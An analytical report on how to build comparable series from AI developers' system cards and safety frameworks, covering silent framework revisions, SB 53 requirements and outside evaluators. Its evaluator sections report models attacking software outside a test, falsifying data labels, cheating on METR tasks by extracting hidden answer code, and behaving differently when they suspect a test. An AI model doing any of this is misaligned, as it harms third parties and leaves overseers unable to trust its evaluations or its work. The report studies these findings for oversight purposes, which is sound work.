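A change of definition probably doesn't explain the move from High to Critical. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, before any of the three findings, and the September announcement links to OpenAI's post about that update. OpenAI could still have interpreted the same words differently, since it bases its overall judgement on several kinds of evidence.

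The finding on Astra seems to have changed between August and September mainly because OpenAI had better evidence. The company attributes the new finding to further tests and doesn't mention further training. Plotting the two findings as separate points would suggest that Astra became more dangerous in 25 days, when OpenAI may only have become more certain about it.

A real increase in ability is the most likely main cause of the change between February and September. GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra are different models, and OpenAI's results on other cybersecurity tests show Astra well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. To estimate the size of the increase, an assessor would need results for GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra on the same tests, because the labels give only an order. GPT-5.3-Codex may have been just below High or well above it, and Astra may be just above Critical or far beyond it.

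Critical is the top level of OpenAI's scale, so OpenAI would also rate a model much more capable than Astra as Critical. Benchmarks saturate in the same way. The European code of practice requires a developer's scale for each risk to include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Tier 3 for cyber risk in the Frontier Governance Framework closely matches OpenAI's description of Critical. If Astra has reached Tier 3, OpenAI would seem to need a new tier above it to satisfy the code, which would create a break in series in its ratings.

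OpenAI is also revising the voluntary framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the rewrite on 18 August, between the two findings on Astra. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI is rewriting the framework because its models are approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dates from 2023. That is a good reason to write new thresholds, but it means the definitions are likely to change just as models reach them. OpenAI could keep its findings comparable by rating Astra under both versions.

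### Anthropic's rewrite and its second framework

Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, shortly after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The rewrite affected the continuity of the company's risk findings in several ways.

The current thresholds for weapons risk don't match those in version 2.2, which had two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached CBRN-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such weapons and use them. It reached CBRN-4 if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, for example by designing new weapons or greatly speeding up existing work. The current thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, instead separate known weapons from novel ones. A model that greatly sped up a state's work on a known agent would meet the wording of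 CBRN-4, but it doesn't seem to fit CB-2, which is about novel weapons. An assessor therefore shouldn't treat CBRN-4 and CB-2 findings as one series.

The timing of assessments changed too. Version 2.2 required a full assessment when a model had become notably more capable, which Anthropic defined as a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods), or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up. Version 3.0 dropped this rule, and Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so a new assessment is no longer by itself evidence that something about the model has changed.

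Anthropic also removed its commitments to pause training and to delete a model's weights (the learned values that make it work) if it couldn't meet its own safeguards. It now commits to delaying development to contain catastrophic risk only while it has a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic said it wanted to make commitments it could realistically keep on its own, and to set out what the whole industry should do together. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called such changes at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta a "moving goalpost".

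This last change doesn't prevent capability findings from being compared over time, because a model's abilities don't depend on what Anthropic has promised to do about them. The consequences of those findings are harder to compare, because a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could commit Anthropic to stopping under version 2.2 but might not under version 3.0. The change may also affect which models appear in the record, since Anthropic could now release a model that it would have had to hold back under the old policy.

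For SB 53, however, the governing document is the separate Frontier Compliance Framework, not the voluntary scaling policy. Anthropic gave the compliance framework its own risk tiers, and according to its changelog, which Zhu reproduces, they changed on different dates:

| Date | Change to the compliance framework |
|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | First version |
| 2 March 2026 | Revised risk tiers in all four categories; first tiers for harmful manipulation |
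| 8 June 2026 | Revised thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 24 July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated AI research again |

The first legal break therefore came on 2 March, a week after the better-known rewrite. The threshold for automated AI research then changed twice in less than seven weeks. Findings that a model was below this threshold in May, early July and September would be based on three different definitions. The three earlier texts have been withdrawn, so outsiders can't check how large the edits were.

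The table matches each Opus release to the framework versions Anthropic had in force on the date of the system card. The match is approximate because some testing may have taken place under an earlier version.

| Release | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | 2.2 | 1 |
| Opus 4.7, 16 April | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Opus 4.8, 28 May | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Opus 5, 24 July | 3.4 | 1.2 or 2 |
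| Opus 5.5, 22 September | 3.4 | 2 |

No two successive model releases can be shown to fall under the same versions of both the compliance framework and the scaling policy. It is unclear which version of the compliance framework applied to Opus 5, because version 2 has the same date as the model's card. The differences within version 3 of the scaling policy are probably manageable. Anthropic published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for each of those revisions, and Zhu found only five material changes between versions 3.0 and 3.1. There is no such record for the compliance framework, which is the document SB 53 relies on.

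### How many changes developers' explanations identify

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) measures how well an assessor could find these breaks by reading each developer's changelog. It covers safety frameworks and excludes system cards, so it concerns the definitions behind risk findings and not the findings themselves.

Zhu collected 43 framework files from twelve developers, including files that developers had replaced without a new version number. Zhu also collected nine related documents and all the developers' published explanations of their revisions. Seven developers had at least two labelled versions. From these, Zhu selected twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them. A commitment is any statement that binds the developer to a practice, whether as strongly as "must" or as weakly as "may".

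A change counts as material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who carries it out, how strongly it binds, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a result. Zhu then asked what someone who read only the developer's explanation would learn about each material change:

- Meta's changelog says that the measure for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Zhu counts this as announced.
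- Microsoft's changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not that reviews every six months became reviews at least every twelve. Zhu counts this as partly announced.
- OpenAI added a footnote in version 2 saying that models derived from one below High will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this, so Zhu counts it as silent.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the explanation doesn't identify. It has a strict and a lenient form:

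strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Eight of the twelve pairs had an explanation to check. They contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent, 134 partly announced and 140 announced. The strict rate, which counts both silent and partly announced changes, is 252 / 392, or 64%. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 118 / 392, or 30%. The other four pairs, all xAI's, have no rate because xAI published no explanations.

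The results vary widely, as the most recent of the twelve pairs for each of the five developers shows:

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakened, removed or moved, excluding additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, first version to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
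| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 44 | No explanation | No explanation | 71% |

Long explanations of framework changes were not always complete. Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, and Google's explanation of version 3.1 had 358. Explanations that listed more separate items tended to identify more of the changes, but eight pairs are too few to establish a firm pattern.

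Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. If the 173 new commitments are also counted as changes, the share falls to about 48%. Only eight changes moved a commitment to another document, and excluding them leaves the 75% figure about the same.

Under the strict standard, developers did not identify 70% of the commitments they weakened, removed or moved, against 52% of those they strengthened. Under the lenient standard, the figures were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Developers therefore mentioned the general subject of both kinds of change about equally often, but were less likely to make the change clear when it weakened a commitment. Zhu doesn't claim that they meant to hide anything.

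One change to Google's framework directly affects risk ratings, because the same model could be above a level in version 2.0 and below it in version 3.0. Version 2.0 set the level for a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 requires that a model "has been used" to speed up progress beyond "historical rates". Google said in its announcement that it had sharpened its definitions, but the new one has no number. It also excludes a model that could double the pace of research if nobody has yet used it that way.

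Changes to thresholds and triggers had a strict rate of 60% and a lenient rate of 18%. Changes to test methods had rates of 72% and 41%, respectively. Zhu draws no conclusion from differences between categories, but judging by both sets of figures, a changelog seems to be a poor substitute for comparing the two texts.

The reliability of the percentages depends on how Zhu coded the data. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted almost all the rest after a spot check. Further runs by Claude models led Zhu to re-examine 249 disputed entries. No other person coded the data independently. Anthropic, which made the Claude models, is also one of the companies in the study. When its revisions are excluded, 67% of the changes to existing commitments are still weakenings, removals or moves.

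The coders agreed well on whether a change was material but less well on whether a developer had announced it. On the second question, two other Claude models had agreement scores of 0.59 and 0.60 with Zhu's codes, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. A score of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Most disagreements were about whether a change was fully or partly announced.

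The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Both rates also depend on how changes are counted. When Zhu grouped changes by document section and counted a whole section as announced if any change in it was announced, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The conclusion that developers' explanations miss many material changes is therefore more reliable than any exact percentage.

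SB 53's requirement to justify material modifications has not obviously helped so far. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% for the five completed after it. Eight revisions are too few to show what the law caused, and a developer can satisfy the statute by explaining why its framework changed without listing every change. A system card might explain a new threshold that the framework's changelog omits, but Zhu excluded system cards and so would still count that change as silent.

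## Can the involvement of third-party evaluators be tracked?

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The Legislature didn't define a third-party evaluator or specify what the evaluator must have been involved in. A developer could write that outside experts tested the model, list their names, or explain what each expert did and saw. All three seem to fit the wording, but only the last gives a reader much to compare with the next report.

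OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives much more detail about some outside evaluators than others. In an appendix on dots, a set of always-on agents powered by Astra, the company reports only that "internal and external teams" attacked them in tests. In the main text, OpenAI says that four private firms tried to break Astra's safeguards but does not name them. It also reports that Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days.

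The statute forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Inventing an evaluator would break that rule, but a vague, true statement probably wouldn't. The duty to describe redactions doesn't seem to cover details left out of a summary, so readers may not know that anything was omitted.

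### What to record about each evaluator

"Involvement" covers several things that can change independently, so an assessor should record each one separately.

| Component | Why a change matters |
|---|---|
| Who did the work | Another evaluator may use other tests |
| Kind of work | Testing a model is different from reviewing the developer's own assessment |
| Risk area | A new name may cover a new risk or repeat an old one |
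| Version tested | An early checkpoint may behave differently from the released model |
| Time allowed | A short test may miss rare behaviour |
| Safeguards on or off | Tests with safeguards off are better at showing ability, and tests with them on show what users can get |
| Access to reasoning or internals | Reasoning can reveal that the model suspected a test |
| Payment and other business | Both affect independence |
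| Right to publish | Without it, an evaluator's silence means little |
| Findings | A name alone gives no result |

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required several of these details. There is a precedent for checking reports against such a list. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reporting framework called STREAM to see which details of the chemical and biological tests they omit.

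Tracking third-party evaluators requires checking what each outside organisation did. The Astra card names five organisations that tested the model, but it also names FutureHouse, Gryphon Scientific, Dyno Therapeutics and Velocity Bio, which supplied or helped to build tests that OpenAI ran itself. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm OpenAI's safety claims or add evidence to them. Supplying questions doesn't fit that description, so a count of every outside organisation in the card would wrongly include these four as evaluators.

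Between five and nine outside organisations tested Astra. The exact number is unclear because the four unnamed firms may include some of the five named organisations.

### Outside testing in the Astra card

OpenAI describes the work of the five named testers and the four unnamed firms in separate passages of the card. In the table, "helpful-only" means a version of the model trained not to refuse requests. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, and prompt injections are hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as emails.

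| Evaluator | Subject | Version and safeguards | Time | Access to reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Out-of-scope attacks, sabotage, ease of monitoring | Not specified | "Limited" for the monitoring tests | Yes |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Near-final version, safeguards not specified | Three days | For two days |
| SecureBio, a non-profit | Biology | Pre-release and helpful-only versions, plus two with safeguards | Not specified | Not specified |
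| Irregular, a security lab | Cyberattacks | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Gray Swan, a security testing company | Prompt injection | Safeguards on | Not specified | Not specified |
| Four unnamed firms | Jailbreaks | Safeguards on | Not specified | Not specified, but they could see which stage blocked a request |

None of these passages states who paid the evaluator or whether the evaluator was free to publish. Each includes at least one finding, though the only one for the four unnamed firms is that none of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

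Gaps in the table limit what a reader can conclude from the scores. Gray Swan estimated that attackers with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had its safeguards on, but OpenAI doesn't say whether Sol did, so the safeguards may account for some of the improvement.

Irregular's results are easier to use because they include both models' scores on the same challenges. Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks that involved attacking real software and hardware, and Sol solved 34. An evaluator that retests the previous model can provide the continuity that developers' own tests often lack.

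Apollo's result shows why a dataset should record an evaluator's time, access and conclusions along with its scores. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But in 41.1% of samples at one setting, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had so little time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

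### What the UK institute published later

The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra tried to slip malicious code into software outside the exercise. According to the card, Astra took such out-of-scope actions in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute was still running follow-up experiments to find out how much that affected its behaviour.

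The institute released its own results on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI published the card. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* gives a rate of 29.2% for Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 12% and 29.2% figures may cover different instructions or count different actions, so the difference between them doesn't show that either is wrong. An assessor should keep both but not treat them as repeated measurements of the same thing.

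The later results gave the safeguard setting and a rate for the previous model, Sol, both of which are missing from the card's account of the test. Astra attacked outside targets more than four times as often as Sol on this test, although OpenAI's opening summary describes Astra as the better aligned of the two. Both can be true, since OpenAI based its conclusion on a wider set of tests. But a reader who had only the card couldn't have known that Astra did worse than Sol in the institute's results.

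Where information appears in the card also matters. The opening summary makes seven points about Astra's safety, including one that mentions external jailbreak testing, but it names no outside evaluator and omits the institute's finding, which appears much further down. SB 53 requires only summaries, so a developer that published just those seven points might still have met this requirement.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

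METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is better documented than most because METR (2026) published its own account of the terms. OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint and to a version without the usual restrictions, let it read the model's raw reasoning, and updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR focused on capabilities rather than alignment.

METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, but the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats such attempts:

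| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared with it. Recording this simply as "METR confirmed the rating" would overstate how independent the evidence was.

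METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. According to METR, both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information, and METR didn't change its conclusions or tone because of it. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

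This arrangement matches OpenAI's earlier answers to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025). OpenAI said that evaluators could publish freely about tests on a released model, but that results from pre-release tests needed its approval or stayed confidential. It also kept the final say over what went into its system cards. An assessor should record METR's right to publish as "with approval" instead of yes or no.

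OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June, the same day as METR's post, when it gave a small group of trusted partners early access at the US government's request. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July. It is unconfirmed whether either card repeats METR's warning about its figures. METR's test should count only once in the record, even if both cards mention it.

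### OpenAI's reports as a series

Less is on record about outside testing of OpenAI's earlier models. Between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6, the company published the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) on 5 March and the GPT-5.5 card on 23 April.

| Release | Outside evaluators on record | Access to the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
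| GPT-5.5 | Apollo | Apparently yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR, Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular, UK AI Security Institute | METR yes, Apollo no, others unconfirmed |
| GPT-6 Astra | Five named, four unnamed | UK institute yes, Apollo for two days, others not specified |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | None named | Not applicable |

Apart from METR's test, the table's entries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from comparisons in the Astra card. Evaluators may have run some of those comparisons after the older models came out, so the table doesn't establish what OpenAI reported about those models when it released them.

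Anyone tracking third-party evaluations also needs to check which variant of a model each evaluator tested. OpenAI (2026) relies mostly on its safety tests of GPT-5.5 to judge GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting that applies more computing power to each of the model's answers. An outside test of either variant doesn't show that the evaluator used the other.

OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card on 22 September, in an appendix that lists no outside testers. The evaluators named in the main text tested Astra, so an assessor shouldn't record them as evaluators of the two smaller models.

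Every component of outside involvement in the 2026 model reports from Google, Meta and xAI is still unconfirmed, so they can't be compared with OpenAI on this point. Their frameworks don't provide the missing information. SB 53 requires a framework to describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but that is a general policy, not a record of who tested a particular model. For example, the outside assessments cited in xAI's December framework don't show who tested any later Grok model.

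### Why counting evaluators misleads

A model can have more third-party evaluators than its predecessor and still receive less scrutiny. For example, a developer might give three evaluators two weeks each with one model and six evaluators three days each with the next. The number of evaluators doubles, but total testing time falls from 42 evaluator-days to 18. Scrutiny falls further if only the first three evaluators could read the model's reasoning.

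Apollo's work for OpenAI shows that an evaluator's access can change from one model to the next. Apollo compared Astra's awareness of being tested with that of GPT-5.5 because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. It therefore seems to have had that access for GPT-5.5, lost it for Sol, and regained it for two days with Astra. A list of evaluators' names would include Apollo for all three models but would not show these changes. Access can also differ between evaluators of the same model, since METR could read Sol's reasoning.

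A missing name is just as hard to interpret. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, but the Astra card describes no METR test. There are at least three possible explanations:

- METR didn't test Astra before release.
- It did so under terms that kept the test confidential.
- It had begun work that was unfinished when the card came out.

Evaluators' publications can help show whether they were involved. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no evaluation of Astra between those of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. METR therefore probably didn't publish an evaluation of Astra before late September, but it may have done one without publishing it. METR also lists a risk assessment exercise that ran from August to October, so such work can easily continue past a model's release date.

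### The embedded evaluators pledged in September

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) sets out the case for such access. Outsiders have usually tested a final checkpoint shortly before release, but the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. Some of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. An outsider who receives only a finished model has little chance of examining those procedures or the earlier stages of development.

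Anthropic moved first, naming the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also lists SecureBio as an evaluator and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

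These evaluators differ in how independent they are. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, while the non-profits in its planned pilots would use their own funds. Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. If a future system card named both Accenture and METR, a reader would need this background to judge how much weight to give each.

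On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access Altman promised. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord that AI companies signed in late September, without mentioning Altman's earlier pledge. If he is right, recording both companies' arrangements as "embedded" would hide a real difference in access.

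Some of that access depends on whether employees feel free to talk to evaluators, which reports are unlikely to measure. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

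No system card is yet known to include an embedded evaluator's findings. Timing is enough to explain this for most of the cards published since the pledges. Anthropic published its Opus 5.5 card on 22 September, and OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and Luna to the Astra card the same day, before either company had announced embedded access for METR. METR did evaluate Opus 5.5, but it lists that work as a partnership and dates it to the day of release, more than three weeks before Anthropic announced the new access. The release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November was the first clear opportunity for the METR team's work to appear in a report, but whether it did is unconfirmed.

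The findings may also appear outside a system card. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly on whether they hold. A claim such as "our monitoring covers all internal use" concerns the company and may apply to several models at once. METR has already done this broader kind of work by reviewing several of Anthropic's Risk Reports. A developer could mention one such review in every card it publishes for months, and an assessor who counted each mention would count one evaluation several times.

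## How could an assessor build a series from these reports?

An assessor should create one row for each statement a developer makes about a model, such as a test score, a risk rating or an account of outside testing. One row per model would be too coarse, because statements in the same system card can refer to different snapshots, safeguards and framework versions. Zhu's study of safety frameworks is a good template, though system cards need extra steps.

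### The procedure

1. Save every version of the card with its web address, the download date and a file hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so two files with the same title but different hashes are different documents.
2. Give the model a fixed identifier and record its parent, meaning the version that the developer names as its predecessor.
3. Record which version of the framework was in force on the card's date, and save a copy of the framework.
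4. Copy each relevant statement word for word, with its page number.
5. Code the statement, recording the result, the developer's response to it, and the snapshot, safeguards and test settings.
6. Compare the entry with the parent's, mark it as comparable, comparable with adjustment or not comparable, and give the reason.
7. Have a second person code a sample of the statements without seeing the first person's codes, and measure how well the two agree.

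The first step is urgent because developers sometimes correct cards within hours. A changelog entry dated 24 November 2025 records that Anthropic replaced a chart in the Opus 4.5 card, which had shown scores on the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark, with one showing scores on a semi-private set. Anthropic also corrected its account of the training data, which had included puzzles from the public test set as well as the training set. An assessor who saved only the first file would have a baseline score that training on the test puzzles could have inflated.

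Identifiers matter because sources name the same model in different ways. Reuel and colleagues found one model listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Benchmark names are just as imprecise. In one of their examples, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" was a single outside organisation's figure for its accuracy on the advanced part of a 500-problem version. They therefore trace each score through five levels: the benchmark family, any composite index, the benchmark, the part of it and the scoring rule.

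For Claude models, an assessor can conveniently take identifiers from Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which lists all models by release date. The models' cards show which earlier model to record as each one's parent. Anthropic calls Opus 5 an upgrade to Opus 4.8, and Opus 5.5 an upgrade to Opus 5. This makes each the next version in the lineage but doesn't establish that Anthropic trained it from the previous one.

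The series needs a separate field for the model snapshot behind each score. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic used the final snapshot for most tests but an earlier one for the AI research tests. For biological tests, it ran several snapshots, including one without safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test. The highest of several scores tends to exceed a typical one, so a developer that tested more snapshots could report a higher score for an equally capable model.

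Recording page numbers lets others check an entry and encourages the coder to read past the summary. On page 2 of the same card, Anthropic rates alignment risk as "very low". On page 32, it adds that the risk is higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview. A coder who read only the summary would miss this change, which matters later in this lineage.

An assessor should try out the coding rules, then fix them before the main work starts. Zhu's first round of coding raised six questions that the original rules didn't answer. Zhu answered them in a second version of the rules, froze that version and checked the coding against it. Zhu also ran 2,130 automatic checks to confirm that each quotation matched the archived text. Such checks catch copying errors but not misreadings, so the procedure still needs a second coder.

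Krippendorff's alpha, the agreement score that Zhu used, measures how well coders agree after allowing for chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Percent agreement is less informative when most answers are the same, as they are for risk findings. Suppose two coders agree on 46 of 50 findings. If they use "reached" and "not reached" equally often, alpha is 0.84. If 90% of their answers are "not reached", alpha is only 0.56, because they would agree on most findings by chance.

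The second coder should be a person, or at least a different AI system from the first. When Zhu had the same Claude model repeat its coding three times, the runs agreed at 0.86 on whether developers had announced a change. Other Claude models agreed with Zhu's own codes at only about 0.6. Repeated runs can show that a model is consistent, but it may be making the same mistake each time.

### Codes for missing information

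An empty cell can mean several things, and each needs its own code.

| Code | Meaning | Example from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | The question does not arise for this model | An SB 53 report for Opus 4.5, released before the law took effect |
| Not tested | The developer did not run the test | Trials with human participants of Opus 5's ability to help with biological weapons |
| Tested but not reported | The developer has a result but does not publish it | Some internal measures of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research |
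| Redacted | The developer removed information and marked the gap | An appendix to the February Risk Report |
| Cannot tell | The document does not settle which code applies | A benchmark that vanishes from the list without explanation |

Developers withhold results for different reasons. Anthropic keeps some measures of research speed private for competitive reasons. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic also described several tests in the Opus 4.5 card as informative without giving the results. The assessor codes both cases as "tested but not reported" and records the developer's reason in a separate field.

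SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, is an example of "cannot tell". Anthropic listed it among the capability tests in its July card for Opus 5, but the corresponding heading in the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 names only three related benchmarks. From the headings alone, an assessor can't tell whether Anthropic stopped running the test or stopped publishing the score. CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, is a clearer case because Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5 card that it had dropped the test because it was saturated.

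Some findings are worded like missing data. Anthropic describes the threat from automated research as "not applicable" to Opus 5, and then explains that the model doesn't cross the threshold, so the right code is "not reached". "Inconclusive" is also a finding. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals scored in the range for Anthropic's second tier of harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the model had only simulated people to influence.

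Treating missing entries as zero can reverse a trend. In this invented series, higher scores mean more dangerous ability:

| Release | Correct entry | Missing treated as zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 35 | 35 |
| 3 | Not tested | 0 |
| 4 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | Redacted | 0 |
| 6 | Tested but not reported | 0 |
| 7 | Cannot tell | 0 |
| 8 | Not applicable | 0 |

The three real scores rise by five points per release. In the right-hand column, the average falls from 27.5 for the first four releases to zero for the last four, as if the danger had disappeared. Recording missing entries as "no risk" has the same effect. If scores above 33 are a cause for concern, two of the first four releases would qualify and none of the last four would.

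For example, Anthropic ran no trials with human participants for Opus 5 because it judged that the model didn't advance the frontier. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of virology questions that include images. Opus 4.8 scored 0.47, and human experts averaged 0.221. Despite these scores, recording a zero for the missing trials would suggest that Opus 5 gives people no help with dangerous biology.

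An assessor should leave missing entries out of averages but can count them by type. If "tested but not reported" entries become more common from one card to the next, the developer is disclosing less of what it knows.

### The Claude Opus lineage

The table applies the procedure to the Opus models released since SB 53 took effect, with Opus 4.5 as a baseline. The mark in brackets shows whether an entry is comparable with the one above it ("comparable"), comparable with adjustment ("adjust") or not comparable ("break"). An entry without a mark has no suitable entry above it to compare with. A dash means an assessor still has to extract the value from the official card. The capability index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

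| Release | Capability index | Chemical and biological weapons | Alignment risk | Automated AI research | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | — | Below CBRN-4 | — | Below threshold | — |
| Opus 4.6, February | — | — | "Very low but not negligible" | — | — |
| Opus 4.7, April | On trend | Not substantially different from 4.6 (adjust) | "Very low", but higher than before Mythos Preview (adjust) | Not substantially different from 4.6 (adjust) | — |
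| Opus 4.8, May | On trend (adjust) | No advance on Mythos Preview (adjust) | Unchanged (comparable) | No advance on Mythos Preview (adjust) | — |
| Opus 5, July | 162.1, above trend (adjust) | Treated as CB-1, not CB-2 (adjust) | Unchanged (comparable) | Not crossed (break) | UK AI Security Institute |
| Opus 5.5, September | 169.1 (adjust) | Treated as CB-1, not CB-2 (comparable) | "Low" (break) | Not crossed (comparable) | METR, Frontier Design (break) |

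The Opus 4.7 row relies on a review of the card and on Anthropic's later statements, so an assessor should check it against the card itself.

Anthropic recalculates every model's capability index value when it adds new models and results, so an old model's value can change without a new test. An assessor can keep the series consistent by taking all the values from the latest calculation instead of copying one from each card. The trend line rises over time, so "on trend" means that Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were improving at about the usual rate.

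Opus 5.5 scores 7.0 points above Opus 5, whose 95% confidence interval runs from 158.0 to 167.3. If the score for Opus 5.5 is about as uncertain and the errors are independent, a gap of more than about 6.6 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. The increase is therefore probably real, but it is only slightly above that threshold, and recalculating Opus 5's score could put it below.

Other tests in the Opus 5 card allow cleaner comparisons. Anthropic changed the virology test only to keep its tools and infrastructure compatible, so the rise from 0.47 for Opus 4.8 to 0.59 for Opus 5 is good evidence of improvement. Opus 5 also made a piece of low-level code 449 times faster, compared with 372 times for Opus 4.7. But between the same two models, the error on a forecasting task rose from 4.78 to 5.68, back above the level Anthropic equates with 40 hours of human effort. An assessor who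 tracked only the forecasting task would think that the Opus models were getting worse.

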